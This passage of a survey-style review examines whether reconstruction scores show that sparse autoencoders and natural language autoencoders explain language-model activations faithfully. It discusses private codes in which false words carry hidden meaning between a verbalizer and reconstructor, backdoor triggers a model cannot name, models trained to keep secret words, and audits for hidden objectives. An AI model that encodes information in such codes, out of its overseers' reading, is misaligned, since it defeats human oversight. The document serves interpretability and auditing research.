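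For a large language model, the bound may be too loose to help. In the NLA for Llama-3.3-70B, 26 layers follow the activation, and if each could double a difference, L would be about 67 million. Researchers can instead run the model on reconstructed activations and measure the output error directly. But even an output error of zero would not establish what the explanation means, because the proof makes no assumption about the code's meaning and applies to gibberish as well as to English. Kůr and colleagues note that the meaning of concepts needs separate evaluation.

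### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld describe a gap between sufficiency and faithfulness. A text is sufficient if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Reconstruction tests only for sufficiency, and a text can be sufficient without being faithful.

Their main example is a model that must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before it answers "Austin", one of its activations encodes Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, so they score equally if the reconstructor recovers only Texas from each. But only the first phrase hints at how the model got to Texas.

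Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the example is idealised, since a real activation would encode more than Texas and the two phrases would not reconstruct it equally well. If the activation still carries some trace of Dallas, the first phrase will probably score higher, and training will favour the more helpful wording. But this would happen because the activation encodes Dallas, whether or not Dallas contributed to the answer. If the activation also carried a trace of the user's polite tone, mentioning politeness would raise the score in the same way.

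A more general reason the score cannot test claims about an activation's role is that the role depends on later layers, while the score depends only on the activation and its reconstruction. For example, two networks could be identical up to the layer where the activation (20, 1) appears, after which the first ignores the country and the second uses it to choose a currency. Any given text leads to the same reconstruction and the same score for both networks, but the claim "the country does not affect the answer" is true only of the first.

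Training adjusts a network's early layers to supply what its later layers need. Finding a piece of information in an activation is therefore still some evidence that the network uses it, but the reconstruction score adds nothing to that evidence.

The same reasoning explains why false statements can survive training. In another of Šekrst and Geld's examples, an explanation mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough to locate the activation. If we replace the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstructed vector.

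Suppose the reconstruction without the false clause is 30 degrees from the original, which is a squared error of 0.268 for vectors of length one. If adding the clause moves it to 31 degrees, the error rises to 0.286. The four candidate texts in the earlier reinforcement learning example had errors at least 0.1 apart, so a difference of 0.018 would not have changed their order. If the clause instead moved the reconstruction to 29 degrees, the error would fall to 0.251 and training would reinforce the clause.

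A defender of NLAs can reply that claims about a model's aims sometimes move the reconstructed vector a long way. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation, the reconstruction moved far enough to yield a vector that altered the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but answer that the score depends on how the word moves the reconstruction, not on whether the word is true. I would limit their argument to cases where the true and false versions of a claim about purpose lead to similar reconstructions, because elsewhere a false claim would affect the score. How often such cases occur is an empirical matter.

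### Information that earns no reward

A text can also say something true and informative about an activation and earn nothing for it. Lek and colleagues derive when this happens. For an activation H and a reconstruction u that both have length one, the squared error is 2 − 2(H·u). Many different activations can lead to the same text, and the reconstructor must give one answer for all of them. Its average error is 2 − 2(μ·u), where μ is the average of those activations, which statisticians call the conditional mean. The best choice of u points in the same direction as μ, so

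lowest average loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The text therefore affects the best achievable loss only through the length of μ. Their example has four equally likely activations: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The table adds two texts to theirs for comparison.

| Text | Activations still possible | Conditional mean | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
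| "Horizontal" | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "Right" | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" rules out half the possibilities but leaves the loss at 2. If the reconstructor outputs "right", its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, and if it outputs "up", its error is always 2. "Right or up" also rules out half the possibilities, but cuts the loss by more than two thirds.

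This can happen even when the conditional mean is not zero. Suppose half of all activations come from neutral reviews and equal (1, 0), a quarter come from positive reviews and equal (0.8, 0.6), and a quarter come from negative reviews and equal (0.8, −0.6). Without any text, the mean is (0.9, 0) and the lowest loss is 0.2. If the text distinguishes neutral reviews from opinionated ones, the loss is 0 for the neutral half and 0.4 for the opinionated half, so the average is still 0.2. The distinction does not lower the loss because the means of both groups point in the same direction.

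Because of the blind spot, the reconstruction objective also doesn't favor an accurate but incomplete statement over a specific guess that is wrong half the time. A verbalizer that can detect that a review is opinionated, but not whether it is positive or negative, can write "opinionated" or guess "positive" or "negative" at random. A random guess leaves both kinds of review equally likely, so the lowest possible loss is 0.4 with either strategy.

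Lek and colleagues assume an ideal reconstructor and a verbalizer that has stopped changing, and their derivation does not show how much of the information in real activations falls into the blind spot. Their examples also depend on symmetry, which real activations may have only approximately. If positive reviews were more common than negative ones, "opinionated" would earn a small reward. The blind spot comes from the choice of loss, so a different loss can remove it. Under the denoising reward that Lek and colleagues propose, "horizontal" earns a reward of about log 2, or 0.69, equivalent to answering one yes-or-no question.

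### Different concepts, same activations

Even a perfect reconstruction may leave several sets of concepts equally possible. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a for formality and b for urgency, which vary independently and follow the same normal distribution centred on zero. We can describe the same activations with c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2. These are also independent and normally distributed, and we can recover a and b from them exactly, so the activations give us no reason to prefer formality and urgency over the two mixtures.

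In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that without assumptions about both the models and the data, no unsupervised method can be sure of separating the independent factors behind a data set. Their experiments agreed with the theory. The methods they tested achieved the properties that the methods' losses encouraged, but the researchers could not identify the well-separated models without supervision. They recommended that later researchers state their assumptions and any implicit supervision.

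Much of the later theory is about which assumptions are enough to make the concepts identifiable. Squires and Ravikumar give a general test. Under certain conditions, any other account of the activations must come from transforming the concepts of the first. A transformation is consistent with the assumptions if they allow both the resulting distribution of the concepts and the resulting relation between concepts and activations. The concepts are identifiable if the only consistent transformations are harmless ones, such as changing the order of the list. In the example of formality and urgency, rotating the two axes is consistent with the assumptions, so the concepts are not identifiable.

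Sparsity can rule out the rotation. If a text is never both formal and urgent, every activation lies on one of two lines, and describing it with a and b takes only one nonzero number, while the mixtures c and d take two. A sparse autoencoder will therefore tend to learn a and b, if the model's real concepts are sparse.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026), Cui, Zhang and colleagues analyze how sparse the concepts must be. They study a simplified SAE that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding and has no sparsity penalty. In one of their examples, three concepts with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 are combined in an activation of only two numbers. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the second and third concepts partly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2).

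An optimal SAE for this case has the right three directions in its dictionary. It takes the dot product of each direction with the activation, sets negative results to zero, and outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reconstruct the activation (0.5, 0.2) perfectly. But the third concept was present and gets a strength of 0, and the first gets the highest strength although the second was really the strongest. The reconstruction error is 0, while the squared error in the concept strengths is 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28.

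Both sets of strengths produce this activation, so no method could recover the original strengths from it alone. The model's later layers cannot either, because they receive the same two numbers. The original strengths may be true of the text, but this activation does not encode them. The example is therefore a serious problem for someone who wants to know what was in the input, but less serious for someone who wants to know what the activation passes on.

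This cancellation does not arise when concepts are so rare that two hardly ever occur together. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit an optimal SAE recovers all the concepts, as long as no two of their directions have a positive overlap. If the dictionary also has exactly as many entries as there are concepts, the solution is unique except for the order of the entries. Ordinary language is far from this limit, since one sentence can be polite, in English and about money. Cui and colleagues conclude that full recovery is mathematically impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. As a partial remedy, they give more weight in the loss to the parts of the activation that seem to mix fewer concepts. In the small language model Pythia-160M, this added an average of 3.8 percentage points to a score for how well names predict a direction's activity.

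Their conclusion is too general, because it depends on how the concept directions are arranged. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) built artificial activations, each a list of 768 numbers, from 4,096 random directions, with 40 active at a time. Random directions in a space this large are nearly at right angles to one another, so they interfere much less than opposite directions do. An SAE with a more powerful encoder, which refines its output in five steps, rebuilt these activations almost perfectly and found nearly the same concepts on every run.

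Nelson and colleagues ask whether two training runs on the same data give the same dictionary and the same strengths. This is a more modest test than whether a run recovers the truth. If two runs give different mechanisms, at least one is wrong, but matching results would not prove that the concepts are real.

They prove that even a fixed dictionary does not guarantee agreement. In the earlier example, both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃ rebuilt h = (3, 4) exactly, and only the sparsity penalty favoured the second. An SAE that allows two active directions and has no such penalty can use either.

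They also give conditions under which separate runs must nearly agree. Directions that occur together must be nearly perpendicular, the concepts must appear in varied combinations and strengths, and the reconstruction error must be low. With the other conditions held fixed, the differences between runs approach zero as the error does. A good reconstruction then supports an interpretation, but only together with facts about the data that the reconstruction score does not measure.

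The experiments show how much depends on those other conditions. In the table, the overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching the two dictionaries.

| Activations | SAE | Squared error | Overlap of active entries | Similarity of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Standard | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.606 |
| Artificial | Five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
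| Pythia-160M | Standard | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M | Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

The SAE with the lower error is also far more stable on the artificial data, but on the real activations the most accurate of the three SAEs is the least stable. Its overlap of 0.375 means two runs share about 22 of their 40 active entries, compared with about 31 for the least accurate SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the more powerful encoder. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations are not sums of a few fixed directions, in which case there would be no correct dictionary to find. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries (2026)* explores this possibility by studying what an optimal dictionary represents when the data do not follow the usual assumptions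 about sparsity.

### Copying and private codes

The freedom to redescribe an activation is even greater when the code is text, since a verbalizer and its reconstructor can learn to use "Tuesday" to mean refunds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss two ways this freedom could let training produce excellent reconstructions with useless explanations.

The simplest way for an explanation to allow a good reconstruction is to copy the input text. An activation is a fixed function of the text the target model has read, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that computed it, so given the whole text it could in principle repeat the computation. The explanation would be accurate about the text, but a reader would learn nothing about what the model had done with it.

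Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the 500-token limit rules out a complete copy. They suggest that, with so little space, describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because the last few sentences before an activation may determine much of its content, and they fit easily within 500 tokens. The researchers do see explanations that quote sentences word for word. Quotation does not dominate, but they accept that it could with more intensive training.

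The other possibility is a private code that the reconstructor can decode but a person cannot. The token limit does little to prevent this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry about 16.6 bits, so 500 tokens can carry about 8,300. According to information theory, rebuilding a long list of independent, normally distributed numbers with an FVE of 0.75 takes one bit per number. Even an activation of 8,000 such numbers could therefore be rebuilt that well from 500 tokens of arbitrary code. Real activations should need fewer bits, because their numbers are related to one another.

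Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely mainly on the warm start and on the penalty for drifting from its style to guard against private codes. In Locatello and colleagues' terms, these are the extra assumptions that an unsupervised method needs. They make readable solutions easier to reach but do not make unreadable ones score any worse at reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training would probably end in a private code if it continued long enough, though they have not observed this in their runs. Fluent text can also contain a code. Some of the experiments with known answers show that a word can fit in a sensible sentence while the reconstructor uses it for something else.

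### Information that may not fit into words

A verbalizer's explanation could also be honest and clear but incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in an activation is "unverbalizable", meaning the model cannot express it in language. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model that a particular trigger sets off. Such a model may be unable to name its trigger even when researchers can detect it by analysing the activations mathematically. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so it may be unable to name the trigger either.

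A high average score would not rule this out. Suppose a trigger occurs in one input out of 10,000 and shifts the activation by an amount whose square equals the average variance. A verbalizer that never mentions the trigger loses only about 0.0001 of FVE. The guarantee about the model's output also concerns an average over inputs, so the output can still be badly wrong on the rare input that matters.

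The scores reported so far leave much more room than that. An FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 means 20% to 40% of the variance is missing from the reconstruction. The missing part may include noise, information the verbalizer has not yet learned to describe, and information that cannot be put into words, but the score does not distinguish between them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the problem does not appear to have hindered their audits. This is only mildly reassuring, because an audit with an NLA would not normally reveal what the NLA had missed unless another method found it. SAEs and linear probes also have gaps, because they detect information along linear directions. A verbalizer is a full language model, so it may be able to read information that the target model stores in a more complicated form.

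### Explanations as hypotheses

The main reply to these arguments is that nobody should rely on the reconstruction score alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes in the explanations and testing them as hypotheses with other methods. A hypothesis can be useful however it arose, and if it is tested, a private code or a false clause in the explanation would waste an investigator's time but need not lead to a false conclusion.

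Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check hypotheses about ordinary behaviour in several ways, but NLAs are meant to help with hidden objectives and strategic deception, where a production model comes with no record of the right answer. Without an independent test, the hypothesis remains unconfirmed.

Their own proposals suggest that the situation is less bleak. They propose that researchers edit a claim about an activation's role and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it does not, the score does not support the claim, and the researchers should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This requires access to the model's activations but no record of its true objectives, so researchers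 can do it on a production model.

Steering can show that an internal state affects behaviour without showing that the explanation describes the state correctly. Suppose a state is explained as the model's belief that it is being tested, and steering against the state changes what the model does. The state might instead encode that the prompt looks artificial, as test prompts usually do. To tell which description is right, researchers would need prompts that fit only one of them, such as artificial-looking requests from real users and tests that closely resemble ordinary work.

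## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Theory shows that an explanation can be wrong even when it reconstructs the activations well, but not how often training produces such explanations. Researchers can count wrong explanations by making the data themselves, so that they know what each activation contains.

To test a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can choose a set of directions, add up a few of them at random strengths and give the SAE only the sums. They can then compare the directions in its dictionary with the ones they chose. To test a natural language autoencoder, they can generate stories from a template such as "[name] went to the [place]" and train a small model on them. A program can then check every statement about a name or a place in the autoencoder's explanations of that model's activations.

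Researchers also ensure that an activation lacks certain information. For example, a program might choose at random, from twelve options, a place that a story mentions only near its end. An activation from the middle of the story cannot contain that choice, so an explainer that names a place should be right by chance one time in twelve. Ordinary text rarely allows such a clean test, because a model can often predict what comes later.

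### Recovering planted directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random directions in activations of 100 numbers each, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE the right settings, 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active ones, which nobody would know for a real model. They tested four designs: TopK, which keeps the 20 strongest entries for every activation; BatchTopK, which requires only an average of 20 across a batch; JumpReLU; and Matryoshka.

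When all the directions were equally common, every design except TopK reached an FVE of about 0.67. But only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a BatchTopK dictionary entry within 37 degrees. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's strict limit on active entries, which they say leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In a more realistic version, the most common direction appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs had an FVE of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all appearances, so an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well on average while missing nearly all the rare directions.

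Reconstruction was still a useful guide to which SAE was better. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), in which some concepts tend to occur together and others occur only when a broader concept does. They trained each design at two levels of sparsity, giving eight SAEs. Ranking these by FVE gives the same order as ranking them by how closely their dictionaries matched the true directions, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. But SAEs of different designs with similar FVE could differ in how well they matched the true directions. At an FVE of about 0.9, the average similarity was 0.64 for one TopK SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK one.

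A wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the right one if the researcher allows too few active entries. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that half of the activations are (1, 1), a quarter are (1, 0) and a quarter are (0, 1). If only one entry can be active at a time, the true dictionary rebuilds (1, 1) with a squared error of 1, so its average error is 0.5. A dictionary that contains (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0) makes an error only on (0, 1), which it rebuilds as (0.5, 0.5), so its average error is 0.125. Training would favour the second dictionary, although one of its entries mixes two concepts.

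### SAEs with random parts

The true directions in real activations are unknown, but researchers can compare a trained SAE with one they have prevented from learning properly. If both score well on a test, a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found real concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues tested three restricted versions of each SAE. In the first, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In the second, they let the directions move at most 37 degrees from their random starting points. In the third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the directions and the thresholds for activity. The table shows results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 dictionary entries.

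| SAE | FVE | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately a single entry picks out texts with some property, such as positive sentiment. For fact editing, the researchers copy the strengths of some entries from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged. In the usual test of entries' names, the SAE with nearly random directions scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

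Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped SAEs match the trained ones, and that passing the usual tests therefore does not show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts. I think "match" is too strong. Guessing scores 0.5 on concept detection, and an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on fact editing, because it leaves every other fact alone. On editing, the SAE with random directions scores 0.05 above that baseline, and the trained one scores 0.22 above it. In their own statistical tests across models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

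The handicaps also leave room for learning. A direction 37 degrees from its random starting point can consist of 0.8 parts of the random direction and 0.6 parts of something learned. Where only the directions are random, the encoder can still learn when a concept is present, and the detection and naming tests measure only that. The random encoder is a fairer baseline for those two tests, and only about 30% of its entries had a naming score above 0.7. But when the researchers kept the directions within 18 degrees of their starting points, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so learned directions cannot explain much of that score.

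A similar comparison randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on untrained Pythia models often get naming and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. Even an untrained model's activations depend on the words in its input, so an entry that is active on "refund" may correctly identify a word in the input, but it cannot be evidence of anything the model has learned to compute.

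### Which SAE tests hold up

SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, includes concept detection, fact editing and naming. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether six SAEBench measures are repeatable, whether they improve as an SAE trains, and, where possible, whether they agree with the truth on artificial activations.

Two of the tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed badly. Spurious correlation removal takes a biased classifier, such as one trained only on examples in which every doctor is a man, and tests whether switching off a few SAE entries removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off a few entries damages the probe for one concept without damaging the probes for related concepts. When Chanin switched off 500 entries, both scores went down as the SAEs trained. Chanin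 also built a perfect SAE from the true directions of the artificial data, and it scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. At the standard setting, targeted probe perturbation scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the dictionary matched the true directions.

Concept detection was the most reliable measure. Its correlation with the truth was mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for concepts that the SAEs had room to learn. But near the top of its range, it no longer distinguishes better SAEs from worse ones. With 16 entries per concept, nearly every trained SAE detected single concepts with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity of their dictionaries to the truth ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

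A newer version of the detection test, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and was the most reliable measure overall. When two SAEs are each tested once with a single entry per concept, a difference of 0.004 between their scores is large enough to trust. The older version requires a difference of 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues used the older version, and their trained SAE beat the one with random directions by 0.03. They averaged over three runs, which made the comparison steadier, but the test's imprecision may still explain part of the apparent match between the two SAEs.

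The fact-editing and naming scores were also fairly repeatable, but Chanin could not compare them with the truth, because artificial activations come with no text to name and no model to edit. Reconstruction error distinguished between SAEs more clearly than any other measure, but the planted directions show that a precise measurement of reconstruction can still miss most of the concepts.

### Private codes in template stories

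In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran a comparable experiment on NLAs, training small language models on 120,000 template stories. A program chose each story's name, place, object, activity and ending from lists of 8 to 20 options. The activations came from a point after the object and before the activity. The name appears again later in the story, so the model needs to retain it. The place and object are not repeated, so they are harder to find in the activation. The activity and ending cannot be in the activation because they come later in the story.

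Dingeto then trained an NLA on these activations, first with a warm start on descriptions of whole stories and then with reconstruction training, in which the verbalizer learned from its own best-scoring explanations. The resulting explanations always filled in all five details, including the two that the activation could not contain. The verbalizer probably learned to do this from the warm start, because the descriptions used there included those details. The reconstructions still scored between 0.71 and 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for matching a reconstruction with the wrong activation.

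To see which details the reconstructor relied on, Dingeto changed them one at a time and measured how far the score fell. The table shows the result for a story about Mia. The story's explanation had a score of 0.94.

| Detail | Story | Explanation | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
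| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Dingeto calls a detail grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a threshold, here 0.05. The reconstruction depended on three false details, "market", "mirror" and "paint", and hardly at all on the one true detail. The activation contained no activity for "paint" to misdescribe, so the word must have stood for something else, perhaps the forest, as "Tuesday" came to stand for refunds in the earlier example.

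Such private codes developed in all five standard runs, three on these stories and two on stories about a marketplace. For the affected details, the share that was grounded was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that was true.

A false word might also help reconstruction because its ordinary meaning is close to the truth, as "Paris" would be for "Lyon". Dingeto tested this with a second reconstructor, trained without the verbalizer's explanations. With this reconstructor, the grounded share of the coded details fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true details stayed grounded. A word with a similar meaning should have helped both reconstructors, so the coded words worked only because the verbalizer and the original reconstructor had trained together. The result was almost the same when the second reconstructor had learned from descriptions with the details phrased and ordered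 differently.

In the marketplace stories, probes recovered some details from the activations 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer's explanations gave those details correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Information missing from the activations therefore does not fully explain the codes.

### Training the target model to be readable

One possible remedy is to train the target model so that its activations are closer to their reconstructions. Dingeto found that this made the activations easier to reconstruct by removing information from them. Even newly trained probes could no longer recover that information, although the model predicted text as well as before.

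Dingeto's own method, RECAP, gives the target model outside facts to preserve. It attaches simple linear classifiers to one layer during the model's training, and each classifier has to predict a chosen fact, such as the place in the story, from the activation:

total loss = next-token loss + w × classifier loss

The weight w sets how much the classifier loss counts in training. This loss adjusts the target model's weights as well as the classifiers', so the model learns to store the chosen facts where a linear classifier can read them.

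This worked almost perfectly on the template stories. New probes could read all the chosen details, and new NLAs stated them correctly nearly every time, without private codes. The NLAs still mostly got the activity and ending wrong, but the reconstructor no longer relied on either. The target model's loss rose by 0.001 nats per token, so it gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

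RECAP was less successful on Pythia-160M, which had learned from ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to preserve whether each had occurred recently. New probes then gave a passage with the word a higher score than one without it 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for an ordinary Pythia. But only 44% of the words that a new verbalizer mentioned had occurred, up from 6%. The gap between grounded and true words shrank only from 0.42 to 0.33, so RECAP made the explanations more accurate without removing the signs of a code.

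The increase in loss depends on how many words the model has to preserve. For 64 words, it was about 0.01 nats, too small to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, it was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by 13% to 18%. After 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, the probes' success rate had dropped to about 84%, so a developer would have to use the classifiers in every later stage of training to maintain the benefit.

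RECAP needs no labels on the explanations because it uses labels to train the target model instead. These labels are easy to produce, since a program can check whether a word occurred, but someone has to choose the facts in advance, as with probes. For words outside the chosen 64, probes on the RECAP model were no better at catching false statements than probes on the ordinary model. Where labels exist, a probe also works better than the verbalizer. When both found the chosen words at the same rate, about 80% of the probe's positive answers were correct, compared with 44% to 63% of the verbalizer's statements.

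The classifiers also guarantee only that the model encodes a fact. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed, so the model may store facts that only the classifiers use.

One result suggests that RECAP may have a wider effect. On the stories, choosing just one of the five details prevented codes in all five. Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the other details and has no explanation for why they did not. The finding comes from a single scenario and starting point, but if it held for larger models, developers could label a few easy facts and get more honest wording about everything else.

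### Rewording the explanations of Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs for Claude models. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. If the reconstructor relied on particular words or on the order of the paragraphs, these changes should lower FVE sharply. Each change lowered it only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. They conclude that there is little evidence of hidden codes. Dingeto similarly found that paraphrased explanations kept 89% of the score in a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B.

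These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on spelling, word choice or order, but much weaker evidence against codes like those in the template stories. A paraphrase or French translation of the explanation about Mia would still place her at a market, so a reconstructor that had learned to treat markets as a sign of something else could probably still decode it. To rule out this type of code in Claude's NLAs, the researchers would need to change the meaning of individual claims or use a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer.

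Two other changes did reduce FVE substantially: rewriting the explanations to make them coherent, which included removing contradictory claims, and cutting them to two or three sentences. The drop may also have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both changes remove information, so a lower score is expected and isn't clear evidence of a code.

The result for contradictory claims is still interesting because at least one of them must be false. If removing them hurts reconstruction, some false claims were probably helping it. This could happen even if the reconstructor uses the ordinary meanings of words. For example, an explanation that mentions both Lyon and Paris may help the reconstructor infer that the text concerns some French city, which could be all that the activation encodes. A reader who believed either claim might still be misled.

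### From toy models to large ones

The template stories show that ordinary reconstruction training can produce private codes without anyone rewarding them. We cannot infer from them how common such codes are in NLAs for large models, because the two settings differ in ways that could make the codes either more or less common.

Dingeto's explanations had to fill in five details, two of which the verbalizer had no way to determine. It could use those two to carry a code without displacing a true statement. A verbalizer for a large model can write about something else when it lacks information about a detail. The stories also differed from one another in only a few words, so a very small code could distinguish them. However, larger models are more capable and could learn subtler codes. The Pythia experiment used ordinary text and still found many words that were grounded but false, although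 its explanations also followed a template.

There is a stronger argument for taking SAEs' failures on artificial data seriously. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its activations are sums of directions, which may be only roughly true of a language model's, so a design that fails on the benchmark is very unlikely to work on a language model. Success is less informative. TopK recovered nearly all of the equally common directions, but on real activations its handicapped versions were about as competitive with its trained version as the other designs' handicapped versions were with theirs.

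Researchers can get closer to realistic conditions by planting a known fact in a full-sized language model. Bazzani and Mossing applied NLAs to versions of Qwen3-8B trained to keep a secret word, and to an ordinary Qwen3-8B with a vector for one of 58 concepts added to its activations. The NLAs' explanations revealed both the secret words and the added concepts more often as the NLAs were trained further.

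Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations revealed the period in which a book was written, and whether they mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had to answer immediately. Both scores rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that explanations may drop details that contribute little to reconstruction to make room for those that contribute more. If so, a method that recovers a planted word may still miss the information an auditor wants, because fine-tuning or an added vector can make the planted word unusually prominent in the activation.

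## Checks of explanations against the text the model read

Most activations that people want explained come from ordinary text, where nobody has planted a secret word or a known direction. Researchers can still check each claim in an explanation against the text the model read and count the confabulations, which are claims that are false or that the text doesn't support.

### Splitting an explanation into claims

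Lek and colleagues use a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to judge explanations against the source text. The judge reads the explanation and the text up to the token that produced the activation. It splits the explanation into single claims and marks each one as supported if the text states or implies it, contradicted if the text is incompatible with it, and unsupported otherwise. To mark a claim as supported or contradicted, the judge must quote the words that justify the label.

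One of the source texts reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B produced an explanation that gives the man's real name in three different ways, all wrong. A judge could split it like this:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The final clause gives a man's real name | Supported |
| His full name is Kristopher Ellis | Contradicted |
| His real last name is Scott Gellell | Contradicted |
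| His full name is Tracy Ellzell | Contradicted |
| A full stop or a continuation comes next | Not assessed |

Lek and colleagues do not count predictions about later text. Of the four remaining claims, three are wrong, a rate of 75%. All three wrong names contain the letters "ell", as does the correct name, "Grizzell", and "Ellzell" also shares its ending, "zell". If the activation came from the end of the surname, it may have encoded those letters, and the verbalizer may have generated names containing them.

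The rate also depends on the judge's instructions. Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, told their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to give partial credit and to skip any claim it could not settle. Lek and colleagues' judge counts such claims as unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their judge and found it generally reliable but sometimes wrong. Comparing rates within one project is therefore safer than comparing them between projects.

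### Which claims tend to be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 sort the claims made by their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 into themes, entities and details, from least to most specific. For a passage about Korean historical records, a theme claim might be that the text concerns the records of the Joseon dynasty, an entity claim might be that it mentions a man named Jungjong, and a detail claim might be a supposed quotation. Zhang and Turner put the share of true claims at 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details.

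Broad claims are more likely to be true by chance, and these percentages do not account for that. Many more texts concern Korean history than mention Jungjong, and a claim such as "this is formal writing" would often be true of a text chosen at random. So the gap between 64% and 24% does not show that the verbalizer reads themes from the activation more accurately than details, but readers still have more reason to believe its claims about themes.

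False claims were usually related to the text. For example, one of the verbalizer's explanations included the false claim that the Korean passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the royal annals of the Joseon dynasty and probably the best-known Korean historical records. A reader who believed this would still have the right idea of the passage's subject.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense if the activations at neighbouring tokens share lasting information about the text, while the verbalizer's guesses vary from one sample to the next. If a true claim is twice as likely as a false one to reappear at a neighbouring token, a single reappearance raises the chance that a claim about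 an entity is true from 28% to about 44%.

However, these ten repetitions are weaker evidence than ten independent explanations would be, because the same verbalizer wrote them all from activations that reflect nearly the same text. If it associates any mention of Joseon records with the *Sillok*, it may repeat that mistake at every token.

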